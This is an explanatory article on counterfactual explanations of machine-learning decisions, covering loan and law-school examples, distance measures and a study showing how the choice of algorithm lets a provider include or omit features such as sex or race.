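# Counterfactual explanations of model decisions: why one decision has many, and how the choice among them can mislead

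## What a counterfactual explanation is and why one decision has many

A counterfactual explanation states changes to an input that would make a model give a different, specified decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank tells a customer that it refused them a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The explanation is called "counterfactual" because it describes a situation that did not occur, in which the customer earns more.

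Lenders and employers use statistical models to sort applications, and many of these models are too complicated for a customer to understand how they work. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because it can be found by changing the model's inputs and observing its output, without examining its inner workings. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe counterfactuals as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions made about them. The idea is a little older than the 2017 paper. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace it to a 2014 article by Martens and Provost, who explained why software had assigned a document to a category by finding the words whose removal would change that category.

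One decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and all of them can be true at once. The party that runs the model (the provider) chooses which explanation to give, and therefore what the applicant learns.

### A loan model with three features

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". It uses features, which are recorded properties of a case, such as income, years in a job and number of debts. Most classifiers turn the features into a score and compare it with a threshold. Fernández-Loría and colleagues insist on distinguishing the score from the decision, since a lender may approve somebody with a high estimated risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. The applicant wants the decision explained, so a change in the score matters only if it moves the applicant over the threshold.

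We can picture each applicant as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The decision boundary is the line (or, with more than two features, the surface) where the classifier's decision changes. A counterfactual explanation describes a move from the applicant's point to some point on the other side of the boundary.

Take an invented lender with a very simple model:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 2 × years in job − 4 × open debts

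The model approves an application if the score is at least 30. An applicant with an income of £40,000, two years in the job and one open debt gets 20 + 4 − 4 = 20 points, so the model rejects the application. The applicant is ten points short and could gain them in many ways, four of which are listed below.

| | Income | Years in job | Open debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | £40,000 | 2 | 1 | 20 + 4 − 4 = 20 |
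| Higher income | £60,000 | 2 | 1 | 30 + 4 − 4 = 30 |
| Longer in the job | £40,000 | 7 | 1 | 20 + 14 − 4 = 30 |
| No debt and a higher income | £52,000 | 2 | 0 | 26 + 4 − 0 = 30 |
| No debt and longer in the job | £40,000 | 5 | 0 | 20 + 10 − 0 = 30 |

All four counterfactuals are true of the model. Yet an applicant who receives the one about a £60,000 income will conclude that the problem was pay. The one about seven years in the job suggests that the problem was a short work history. The two that begin by clearing the debt make the debt look like the obstacle, even though clearing it alone brings the score only to 24. None of these is more the real reason than the others, because the model only compares a sum with a threshold, and nothing in it assigns the missing ten points to any one feature.

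There are more than four counterfactuals. An income of £50,000 with four and a half years in the job also reaches 30 with the debt still open, and so does every other combination on the boundary.

A single decision by a model built on real credit data can also have several counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found three for one credit denial. Replacing the requested loan amount with the average was enough to reverse the decision, as was doing the same with the applicant's annual income or with a pair of credit-score features. They also required that no smaller part of an explanation be enough to reverse the decision, which excludes features that make no difference. The invented lender's four counterfactuals also meet this requirement.

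### What makes one counterfactual better than another

A counterfactual is valid if its changes alter the model's decision while every other feature keeps its present value. All four in the table are valid, so validity gives no basis for choosing among them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists three further standards that researchers commonly apply: proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

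Proximity means a small total change. It requires a distance measure, a formula for the size of a change to the input, which determines which counterfactual is nearest. Wachter and colleagues turned the search for the nearest one into a minimisation problem. But pounds, years and debts have no common unit. Suppose the lender adds up the changes, counting one for each thousand pounds, each year and each debt. Clearing the debt and staying until the fifth year then comes to 3 + 1 = 4, the smallest total of the four counterfactuals. If the lender counts time in months instead, the same counterfactual comes to 37, while clearing the debt and earning £52,000 comes to 13 and is now the nearest, even though the model is the same.

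Sparsity means that few features change. Here, a higher income alone and a longer stay alone are the sparsest options, and they tie because each changes one feature. *NICE* (2021), a paper on a search method of the same name, treats sparsity as just another distance, the number of features changed, and acknowledges that this count is very rough. Pay rises of £1 and £20,000 both count as one change.

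A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real cases. Dandl and Molnar, in a textbook chapter on counterfactuals, give the example of a flat with ten rooms and 20 square metres, which an explanation of a rent estimate should not include. In *counterfactuals*, a paper about a software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) measure plausibility by a counterfactual's distance from the closest cases in the data. If hardly any of the invented lender's past customers earned £60,000 after two years in a job, the income counterfactual scores badly on plausibility, although it is as sparse as possible.

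This is common because features of real people tend to move together, so changing one feature alone easily leads away from anybody who exists. The standards can also conflict in other ways. Hinns and colleagues give a toy example of a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000, whom a model would approve either at age 70 on the same income or at age 35 on €65,000. The first option is better on sparsity because it changes only one feature, but the second is better on proximity once both features are on comparable scales. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing search methods, is built on the premise that no single measure can capture the quality of a counterfactual. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no definitive best method in the available experiments and adds that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals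 that differ significantly.

### Counterfactuals as advice

People naturally read a counterfactual as advice. Researchers call the changes a person would have to make to get the favourable decision recourse, and they usually measure the effort involved by the same distance that defines proximity. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which concerns the next application, from contesting a decision, which aims to make the provider revoke the decision it has already made.

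A counterfactual can correctly explain a decision and still be useless as recourse. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a patient of a high risk of a heart attack and would not have done so if the patient were not male. This explanation is accurate, but the patient cannot act on it. Someone who suspected a lender of discrimination, however, would very much want to see this kind of counterfactual.

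Even where people can change the features, a valid counterfactual may be bad advice, because it holds everything else constant, while real actions usually change other features too. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes this point with income and length of employment, and it also applies to the invented lender. An applicant who follows the income counterfactual by moving to a new job at £60,000 starts again at zero years, scores 30 + 0 − 4 = 26 and is refused again. An applicant who stays in the same job for three more years and gets a raise to £48,000 scores 24 + 10 − 4 = 30 and is approved, with less than half the pay rise given in the explanation.

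Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues say that counterfactuals that ignore cause and effect are generally unsuitable for recourse, though they may suggest a direction to take.

### Two meanings of "Rashomon effect"

Researchers often call this abundance of explanations the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same violent incident. Breiman (2001) introduced the name to statistics with a different meaning.

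Breiman was comparing models. If a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them, there are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit the data almost equally well. Breiman gave three such equations, with errors within 1% of one another, that shared almost no variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions that had about the same error but each gave a different picture of the data.

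Model multiplicity is the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy that decide or explain single cases differently. Such models form a Rashomon set, and someone has to choose how close in accuracy they must be to belong. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict Californian house values and included the 16 whose error was within 15% of the best model's.

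Explanation multiplicity needs only one model. The invented lender's formula and the applicant stay the same, yet there are at least four valid counterfactuals. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, use "Rashomon effect" in this sense and remark that it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, a user should see. Dandl and Molnar use the term in the same way, but add that the counterfactuals contradict each other, since one may change a feature that another leaves alone. That seems too strong, because two counterfactuals describe different routes to approval, and both can be open. They conflict only when somebody presents one of them as the only reason for the refusal.

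Explanation multiplicity affects only the explanation an applicant gets for a refusal, but under model multiplicity the refusal itself may depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to train.

### True, and silent about the rest

Another common way to explain a model's output is to list a weight for each feature's contribution. SHAP, a popular method, averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added to the case. The list can cover everything the model uses, but a reader may still not be able to tell what would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built two small decision rules to show this. Both rules return "yes" for a case that has features A and B. One rule requires only A or B, so the answer changes only if both are removed, while the other requires both, so removing either changes the answer. SHAP gives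 A and B a weight of one half each under both rules.

A counterfactual has the opposite weakness. It specifies exactly what changes would have led to another decision, but covers only the features that change. An applicant who is correctly told that an income of £60,000 would have been enough does not learn that their open debt took four points off their score. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing what to disclose gives the decision maker a great deal of power, which a business may use for its own interests.

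The omission matters most with protected attributes, features such as sex or race whose use in decisions the law restricts. Wachter and colleagues reason that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, that person's treatment depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

Dandl and Molnar give an example from a model trained on German credit data. The model gave a 58-year-old woman, an unskilled worker who wanted a 48-month loan, a 24.2% probability of being a good credit risk. They list the ten best counterfactuals that would raise this probability above 50%. All ten shorten the loan, and four also change her sex to male, which Dandl and Molnar take as a sign of gender bias in the model. If a bank had sent her one of the other six, the explanation would have been true but would not have shown that her sex played any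 part.

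## The law school example: how the distance measure selects the explanation

Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help the person affected by a decision understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what they could change to get a better result from the same model later. They argued that providers should give such explanations whether or not European law gives people a right to them.

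Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and the paper considers the ideal one to be the one that changes the person's data as little as possible. Someone therefore has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and the paper's experiment with law students shows how much the explanation depends on that measure.

### The closest possible world

The preference for small changes comes from philosophy. Kment sets out the standard account of counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, before criticising one version of it. On this account, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which p holds. Closeness depends on how much weight each kind of similarity gets.

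Wachter and colleagues also borrowed from the theory of knowledge. They reasoned that a fact q explains somebody's belief in p if that person would stop believing p once q changed. In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, although it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. A counterfactual explanation likewise describes the model rather than the world, so a lender can give one without a theory of what causes people to default.

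Philosophers have never agreed on a measure of closeness. David Lewis, who did most to develop the idea, at first relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity. That sense shifts with context. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on counterfactuals (2019) gives the example of New York and San Francisco, which are alike in their cost of living but not in their topography. Overall similarity also gives wrong answers. Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and the wiring fails is far more like ours than a devastated one, so overall similarity makes the claim false. In 1979 Lewis replaced it with a ranked list of criteria for similarity, and other philosophers soon found counterexamples to the list.

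For the philosophers, closeness determines whether a counterfactual is true, so they disagree about which counterfactuals are true. In machine learning, anyone who can run the invented lender's model can confirm that an income of £60,000 would have led to approval, whichever distance measure they favour. The measure only determines which of the true counterfactuals the applicant hears.

### The search

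Wachter and colleagues find the nearest counterfactual by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data and x′ is a candidate counterfactual. The model gives the candidate the score f(x′), and the target score is y′. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the real person. The number λ sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. If λ is tiny, the best candidate is the person's own data, which miss the target but have a distance of zero. The procedure therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, the target was 0.5 and the published counterfactuals reached 0.51.

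This search is much like training a model, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights, so ordinary training software can do it. Such software improves the result in small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. They therefore started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They added that the other local minima could serve as further counterfactuals for the same person.

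The random starts would add nothing for the invented lender, whose formula is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019), a follow-up by one of the three original authors, points out that the objective has only one minimum when the model is linear. Russell also objected that a large λ in the penalty makes the search unstable, and that a feature that moves in whole steps may jump over the target and never hit it exactly. He replaced the penalty with a requirement that the counterfactual reach or cross the boundary.

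### Measuring change by how much people vary

The formula still needs a d that can add up pounds, years and debts. Wachter and colleagues supplied a common unit by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) in a reference population, usually the data used to train the model:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A feature's MAD is the median of people's distances from the feature's median. Suppose five customers earn £25,000, £30,000, £38,000, £48,000 and £90,000. The median is £38,000, and the distances from it are £13,000, £8,000, £0, £10,000 and £52,000, so the MAD is £10,000. It would still be £10,000 if the richest customer earned £900,000, which is why "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" uses it instead of the more familiar standard deviation.

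A £20,000 pay rise then counts as a distance of 2. The more a feature varies in the population, the less distance a given change in it adds. Measuring time in months instead of years also no longer affects the distance, because it multiplies both the change and the MAD by twelve.

The formula keeps the number of changed features low because it adds up absolute changes rather than squared ones. Suppose the invented lender's MADs are 10 for income (in thousands of pounds), 2 for years in the job and 1 for open debts. A change of one MAD then gains the applicant five points for income, and four for years or debts. With absolute changes, doubling the change in income doubles the distance, so the shortest way to gain ten points is to change income alone. With squared changes, doubling the change in one feature quadruples the distance, so it is shorter to spread the change across features. The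 nearest counterfactual would then raise income by about £8,800, add 1.4 years in the job and remove 0.7 of a debt. This changes all three features, and the change in debts is impossible because the number of open debts must be whole.

### One student, three explanations

For their main experiment, Wachter and colleagues used data on American law students. Fairness researchers often use these data because models trained on them show bias against black people. The model predicted a student's average grade in the first year of law school from three features: race, grade average before law school and entrance exam score. It was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, but its 941 weights were still far too many for a student to make sense of. Wachter and colleagues scaled the predicted scores so that 0 was the average, then asked what would have given each of five students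 a 0.

They answered it with three distance measures: unweighted squared changes, squared changes scaled by each feature's standard deviation, and absolute changes divided by the MAD. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted result of −0.57, well below average.

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual data | 2.7 | 18.3 |
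| Squared, no weights | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so an average of 8.4 is impossible. The unweighted distance measure still selects this counterfactual because it treats one point of grade average as equal to one point on the exam. The squared distance to the counterfactual is 5.7² + 2.3², or about 38, while the squared distance to an exam score of 34.9 with unchanged grades is 16.6², or about 276. The network also calculates a score for a grade average of 8.4 just as it does for one of 2.7.

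A student who received the unweighted explanation would conclude that poor grades were the problem, while one who received the MAD-weighted explanation would blame the exam score, even though the network is the same. The scaled squared measure gives nearly the same exam score as the MAD-weighted one but adds a small improvement in grades, as expected of a measure that spreads changes across features.

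### When race appears in the explanation

The data recorded race as a number, 0 for white and 1 for black. The search at first treated it like any other number and returned fractions and negative values. For the student in the table, the unweighted measure proposed a grade average of 2.9, an exam score of 18.4 and a race of −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer counterfactual. The grade average of 8.4 appeared only after this change. The change also removed the race of −1.0, which is meaningless as a description of a person but is a clue that the network gave higher scores for lower values of race.

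With the MAD-weighted measure, both black students received counterfactuals that changed their race. One would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.0, and the other if they had been white and had scored 35.8 instead of 28.5. The three white students' counterfactuals changed only the exam score.

Wachter and colleagues use this result to illustrate that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the model uses race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it. Any change of race adds to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual includes one only if it helps to reach the target. The white students' results came from the same network, but their explanations left race out because changing the exam score added less distance. Wachter and colleagues also note that a decision that depends on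 race is not by itself proof of unlawful discrimination. For finding systematic bias, they expected large-scale statistical analysis to work better than explanations of single decisions.

Russell re-examined the same five students and found that the evidence of bias was fragile. Only 6% of the people in the data were black, so a change of race counted as a very large distance. He warned that with a slightly less biased model, changing the exam score might always have been the smaller change, and the bias might never have shown. The MAD can't be used to scale a change of race at all. At least half of the people share the median value of any feature that is only ever 0 or 1, so its MAD is zero, and the formula divides by the MAD. Russell used a multiple of the standard deviation instead, but this also depends on how many people belong to each group. Changing race is a move of about four standard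 deviations in a population that is 6% black, but only two in an evenly divided one. A counterfactual is therefore less likely to reveal that the model treats a group differently when that group is a small share of the population.

He used his own simple linear model for these students and generated more than one counterfactual for each person where possible. One white student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0, both the highest of the five. In the nearest counterfactual, an exam score of 32.3 would have led to a below-average prediction for this student. In the next, being black would have led to a below-average prediction, with grades and exam score unchanged.

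Barocas and colleagues see explanations that favour whatever is easiest to change as particularly dangerous, because they can hide the part that race played and lead people to believe that the outcome was within their control.

### The same applicant in another population

An explanation that includes a grade average of 8.4 is easy to reject, but a bad choice of distance measure is harder to notice when every candidate looks reasonable, as in the loan example. The applicant has an income of £40,000, two years in the job and one open debt. The table gives the MAD-weighted distance to each of the four counterfactuals in two populations. Population A has the MADs used above. In population B, incomes lie closer together and people's time in their jobs varies more, with MADs of 5, 4 and 1.

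| Counterfactual | Distance in population A | Distance in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £60,000 | 20/10 = 2.0 | 20/5 = 4.0 |
| Seven years in the job | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| No debt and £52,000 | 1 + 12/10 = 2.2 | 1 + 12/5 = 3.4 |
| No debt and five years in the job | 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 | 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 |

In population A the nearest counterfactual is an income of £60,000, and in population B it is seven years in the job. The lender's formula, its threshold and the applicant are the same in both, so the apparent reason for the refusal changes only because the other people in the data do. A much smaller difference between the populations would have been enough to change it. If the MAD for years in the job in population A rose from 2 to 2.6, seven years in the job would be at a distance of 1.92, nearer than the income of £60,000.

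Barocas and colleagues anticipated this problem with an example of two competing lenders. An extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by the other's, so the two may give the same person different explanations. The researchers call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of the person who has to act on the explanation. That seems right, because how much other people's incomes vary is a poor guide to how hard it is for this applicant to earn more.

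### Whether any distance measure is privileged

Wachter and colleagues offered the MAD-weighted distance only as a sensible first choice that users should refine for their own subject and task, but it has become a convention. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still scales numerical features by their MADs and describes its approach to distance as common practice.

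The convention does not work for every feature, so someone has to choose how to measure the others. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) finds it unclear how to define distance for categories, and counts any change of category as 1. Changing a person's sex then counts as the same distance as changing their income by one MAD. The MAD of a numerical feature can also be zero, as it is for missed payments if more than half of a lender's customers have never missed one. In such cases, the evaluation code in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) divides by a preset unit, or by one millionth if there is none, which makes some distances very large.

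*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists more than half a dozen distance measures in use and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. Comparing them on a standard benchmark does not help much, because the benchmark needs a distance measure of its own. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a method with a measure tailored to its data is bound to score badly on benchmarks that use a generic one.

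One response is to base the distance measure more on the data. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, show that plain Euclidean distance can place counterfactuals where there are almost no real cases. Their measure accounts for how features vary together and moves the counterfactual towards the bulk of the data. On census data, using it in the 2017 method doubled the average Euclidean distance from 0.009 to 0.018. It also doubled the share of a counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours that had the desired outcome, though only from about 6% to 12%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one values plausibility over proximity. When they asked people which of two explanations was more satisfying, no method did best on all three data sets.

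Another way is to ask the people affected. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 participants pairs of counterfactuals for refused loans and asked which was more acceptable. Participants chose the one nearer by an ordinary unweighted measure in about 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In a larger study with 41 participants, the researchers first used each person's choices to estimate weights for how hard that person found it to change each feature. In new cases, participants preferred the counterfactual nearer by their own weights 80% of the time. The refusals were imaginary and the loans had only five features, but the result supports a measure of effort that differs from person to person. To use such a measure, a lender would have to question every applicant, and Barocas and colleagues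 worry about how much of people's private lives this tailoring would expose.

Measuring effort makes sense only if the explanation is meant as recourse. For contesting a decision, Wachter and colleagues had a different justification for adding up absolute changes. Suppose a person wants to check their record for mistakes, and that mistakes in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The probability of a whole set of errors then falls exponentially with the sum of their sizes, each divided by the typical error for its feature. If this sum is the distance, the nearest counterfactual is the most probable set of mistakes that could account for the refusal. This argument supports adding up absolute changes but not dividing them by the MAD, which measures how much people differ from one another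 rather than how large the errors in their records tend to be.

Somebody who wants to contest a refusal because they suspect discrimination needs a measure that counts a change of race as a small distance, so that race appears in the explanation whenever changing it would have made a difference. A measure based on effort or on recording errors would count the same change as a very large distance. Contesting a decision therefore calls for incompatible distance measures, depending on whether the person suspects discrimination or a recording error.

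A distance measure is plainly a poor one if the closest counterfactual changes when the lender counts months instead of years. Otherwise, a measure is better or worse only for a particular purpose, and the model does not determine that purpose. Wachter and colleagues accepted this when they advised that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the closest one, which may involve something the person cannot change.

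## Ten algorithms on forty data sets: how easily a feature can be left out

A lender can download a program for finding counterfactuals, which comes with its own distance measure and search method. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much the explanation depends on which program the lender picks.

They trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a neural network on each of 40 public data sets. For 200 cases from each data set, they explained both models' decisions with ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors returns a rule under which the model refuses whatever the other features are, such as "income below $5,000 a month and age above 35". The twelve methods produced 192,000 explanations in total. Each comparison uses the same model and the same case, so any disagreement comes from the methods.

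### How the algorithms search

CFproto uses gradient search, the same step-by-step approach that Wachter and colleagues used. GeCo is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the fittest candidates from a pool and alters and recombines them to make new ones. SEDC is a best-first search that replaces the person's values one at a time with typical values and continues from the most promising combination so far. DiCE can also use gradients, but in this study it sampled changes at random and then restored as many original values as it could without losing the new decision.

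The other six are neighbour-based, meaning they start from real cases that received the other decision. WIT and NICE(none) report the nearest such case unchanged. Three other versions of NICE copy values from the neighbour into the person's record until the decision changes, favouring proximity, sparsity or plausibility. CBR uses pairs of similar past cases with opposite decisions as templates.

Brughmans and colleagues sort the ten algorithms into two groups. CBR, CFproto, GeCo, WIT, NICE(none) and NICE(plaus) aim for plausibility, usually alongside closeness. DiCE, SEDC, NICE(prox) and NICE(spars) aim only for closeness, which here includes sparsity. The algorithms are somewhat less varied than a count of ten implies, because four are versions of NICE and the researchers ran WIT with NICE's code, on settings that differ little from those of NICE(none).

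### One woman in the census data

The paper's example comes from the Adult data, American census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The example is a 26-year-old widowed Native American woman who does craft and repair work for a local government. The model predicts that she earns less, and the algorithms search for changes that would reverse the prediction.

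| Algorithm | Features changed (of 14) | Sex or race |
|---|---|---|
| CFproto | 10 | Sex |
| SEDC | 6 | Sex |
| WIT | 7 | Race |
| GeCo | 5 | Race |
| NICE(none), NICE(plaus) | 6 | Race |
| DiCE | 2 (age, capital gain) | Neither |
| NICE(prox), NICE(spars) | 1 (capital gain) | Neither |
| CBR | Found no counterfactual | |

Brughmans and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a bank that used such a model for loans. It could hide the part played by sex or race simply by choosing DiCE or NICE(spars). (They also name NICE(plaus) as a safe choice for such a bank, although their own table shows it changing the woman's race.)

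The example is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. NICE(prox) reverses the prediction by changing only her capital gain, to $8,614. NICE(none) gives her the same capital gain but also changes her race, age, working hours, country of birth and statistical weight in the census, because it returns a real person, who happens to be Black. The change of race in that counterfactual isn't needed to reverse the prediction, so it isn't evidence that the model uses race.

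Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) give an example of the same thing in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. They ran the ten algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit data set, and only WIT changed the applicant's sex. But WIT changed all 14 features, while SEDC reversed the refusal by changing only the entry for a bank account.

SEDC's change to the census woman's sex is harder to dismiss, because the researchers ran SEDC with an option for pruning the explanation. Even so, the result is a man who has never married and whose relationship status is "wife".

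An auditor can guard against such padding. The survey *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a method, PreCoF, that treats discrimination as explicit when counterfactuals change only the sensitive attribute. The auditor still needs an algorithm that returns such counterfactuals when they exist.

### Leaving a feature out and putting one in

To measure the provider's freedom, Brughmans and colleagues define relative feature exclusion as the share of features that at least one of the available explanations leaves unchanged. A feature fails this test only if every explanation changes it, so

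exclusion = 1 − (features that every explanation changes) / (all features)

A second measure, relative feature span, covers the opposite aim of putting a feature into the explanation:

span = (features that at least one explanation changes) / (all features)

The invented lender's model has three features. Suppose the lender can choose from only two of the four counterfactuals, a £60,000 income and a £52,000 income with no debt. Both change income, so the lender can leave out debts and years in the job, but not income, and exclusion is two thirds. Span is also two thirds, because neither counterfactual changes years in the job. With all four counterfactuals, both measures are 100%.

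Brughmans and colleagues calculated both measures for each person and then averaged them over people and data sets.

| Explanations available | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four closeness algorithms | 97.0% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Six plausibility algorithms | 98.6% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| All ten | 99.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
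| All ten, SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

A provider with all ten algorithms can therefore leave out almost any feature. Including a chosen feature is harder, but possible for more than three in five. In the census example, 13 of the 14 features, all except capital loss, appear in at least one explanation.

### Whether a provider can hide a feature the model relies on

Much of the 99.6% exclusion requires no choice among explanations. On the random forests, NICE(spars) changed an average of 16% of the features, so it leaves out 84% on its own. Many of those are features that the model hardly uses, and leaving them out hides nothing. Leaving out a feature that the model depends on heavily is more worrying, and an average over all features could conceal many cases where such a feature can't be left out. In monk3, an artificial data set with six features, exclusion for the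 random forest was 96.6%, which works out at one unavoidable feature for every five people. These are probably the features that matter most to the model.

An exclusion of 100% means there are no such exceptions. With all ten algorithms, 21 of the 40 data sets reached 100% on the random forest, to one decimal place. They include the Adult data and both versions of the German credit data, all of which record sex.

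Failed searches may have inflated the exclusion figures, though. CBR's counterfactuals changed 55% of features on the random forests and those of NICE(spars) changed 16%, so the two should differ on at least 39% of features on average. The paper reports an average difference of 13%. The most likely explanation is that Brughmans and colleagues counted a failed search as a counterfactual with no changes. Such a counterfactual leaves out every feature, so a person's exclusion would be 100% whenever one algorithm found nothing.

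The definitions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) make it possible to tell, without averages, whether a counterfactual can leave a feature unchanged. They concern sets of features whose present values guarantee a decision, whatever values the other features take. It follows that a feature is unavoidable only if its value alone guarantees the decision. Otherwise, some combination of values for the other features leads to a different decision, which gives a valid counterfactual without changing that feature. If the invented lender refused everybody under 18, every counterfactual for a 17-year-old would have to change their age. In the lender's formula, no value of income, years in the job or debts guarantees a decision, because a large enough change in the other features can always make up for it.

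This condition is very hard for sex or race to meet. Suppose the lender takes ten points off every woman's score. A woman with an income of £60,000, two years in the job and one debt scores 30 − 10 = 20 and is refused, while a man with the same record scores 30 and is approved, so the difference is due entirely to her sex. The lender can still truthfully tell her that an income of £80,000 would have been enough, since 40 + 4 − 4 − 10 = 30. It would have to mention sex only if it refused every woman, however high her income.

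On the Adult and German credit data, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) almost always found counterfactuals that left out an important feature, even when the search was for eight different ones per person. Such counterfactuals could in principle have been too far from the original case for any algorithm to find. The researchers used SHAP and LIME, which estimates each feature's weight by fitting a simple linear model around the case, to find the three most important features for each of 200 people. They then held one of these features at its present value and searched for counterfactuals that changed only other features.

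The partial exception was a set of loans from LendingClub, which grades each loan using its own assessment of the borrower. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of people. With the grade frozen, DiCE could still find one counterfactual for nearly everyone. Its success rate fell more when it had to find several, but by less than 20 percentage points. SHAP and LIME are imperfect guides to what a model relies on, but these results are better evidence that a provider can hide an important feature than an average over all features would be.

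Brughmans and colleagues show that a provider with several algorithms can nearly always find a true explanation that leaves out sex and race, though they do not give separate figures for these features. They did not test whether their models discriminated, so their study does not show how often a provider would have discrimination to hide.

### Why the algorithms disagree

The paper compares pairs of algorithms by feature disagreement, the share of one explanation's features that the other leaves out. The result depends on which explanation's features are counted. For the census woman, CFproto changed ten features and WIT seven, with five in common. WIT's explanation leaves out half of CFproto's features, but CFproto's leaves out only 29% of WIT's.

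Algorithms with the same aim can still produce different explanations. DiCE and NICE(spars) both belong to the closeness group, yet on the random forests DiCE left out 54% of the features that NICE(spars) changed. NICE(prox) left out only 8% of them, but it is a version of the same program as NICE(spars). GeCo's explanations differed most from the others, mainly because it changed 74% of all features on average.

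The number of changes also explains the gap between the two groups. On the random forests, the plausibility algorithms changed 33% to 74% of features and the closeness algorithms changed 16% to 40%, so the plausibility algorithms give a provider many more features to include. The type of model made almost no difference, as the results for random forests and neural networks were more than 99% correlated.

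With all ten algorithms, span on the random forests ranged from 20% to 100% across the data sets. Brughmans and colleagues found only weak correlations with the number of features and the model's accuracy, and concluded that the variation seems random. Their tables suggest that the type of feature may be a cause, which they did not test. Nine of the ten data sets with only numerical features have a span above 90%, while all 14 with only categorical features have a span below 60%.

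This is to be expected from neighbour-based algorithms. Two people often share a category, such as "widowed", but rarely have exactly the same value on a fine numerical scale, so reporting a neighbour changes nearly every number. The measure counts each change, however small. For example, GeCo changed the census woman's statistical weight from 195,693 to 195,695, and that counts as a feature in the explanation. The span figures for numerical data therefore overstate what a provider could plausibly present as the reason for a decision.

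Better engineering would not remove all the disagreement. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can have every desirable property. For example, no method can do all three of these things: always return an answer, mention only new values, and guarantee that those values change the decision whatever the person's other features are. They distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which guarantees a new decision only if the person's other features stay the same. Most of the disagreement between current algorithms is therefore among methods that produce the same type of explanation but define closeness differently.

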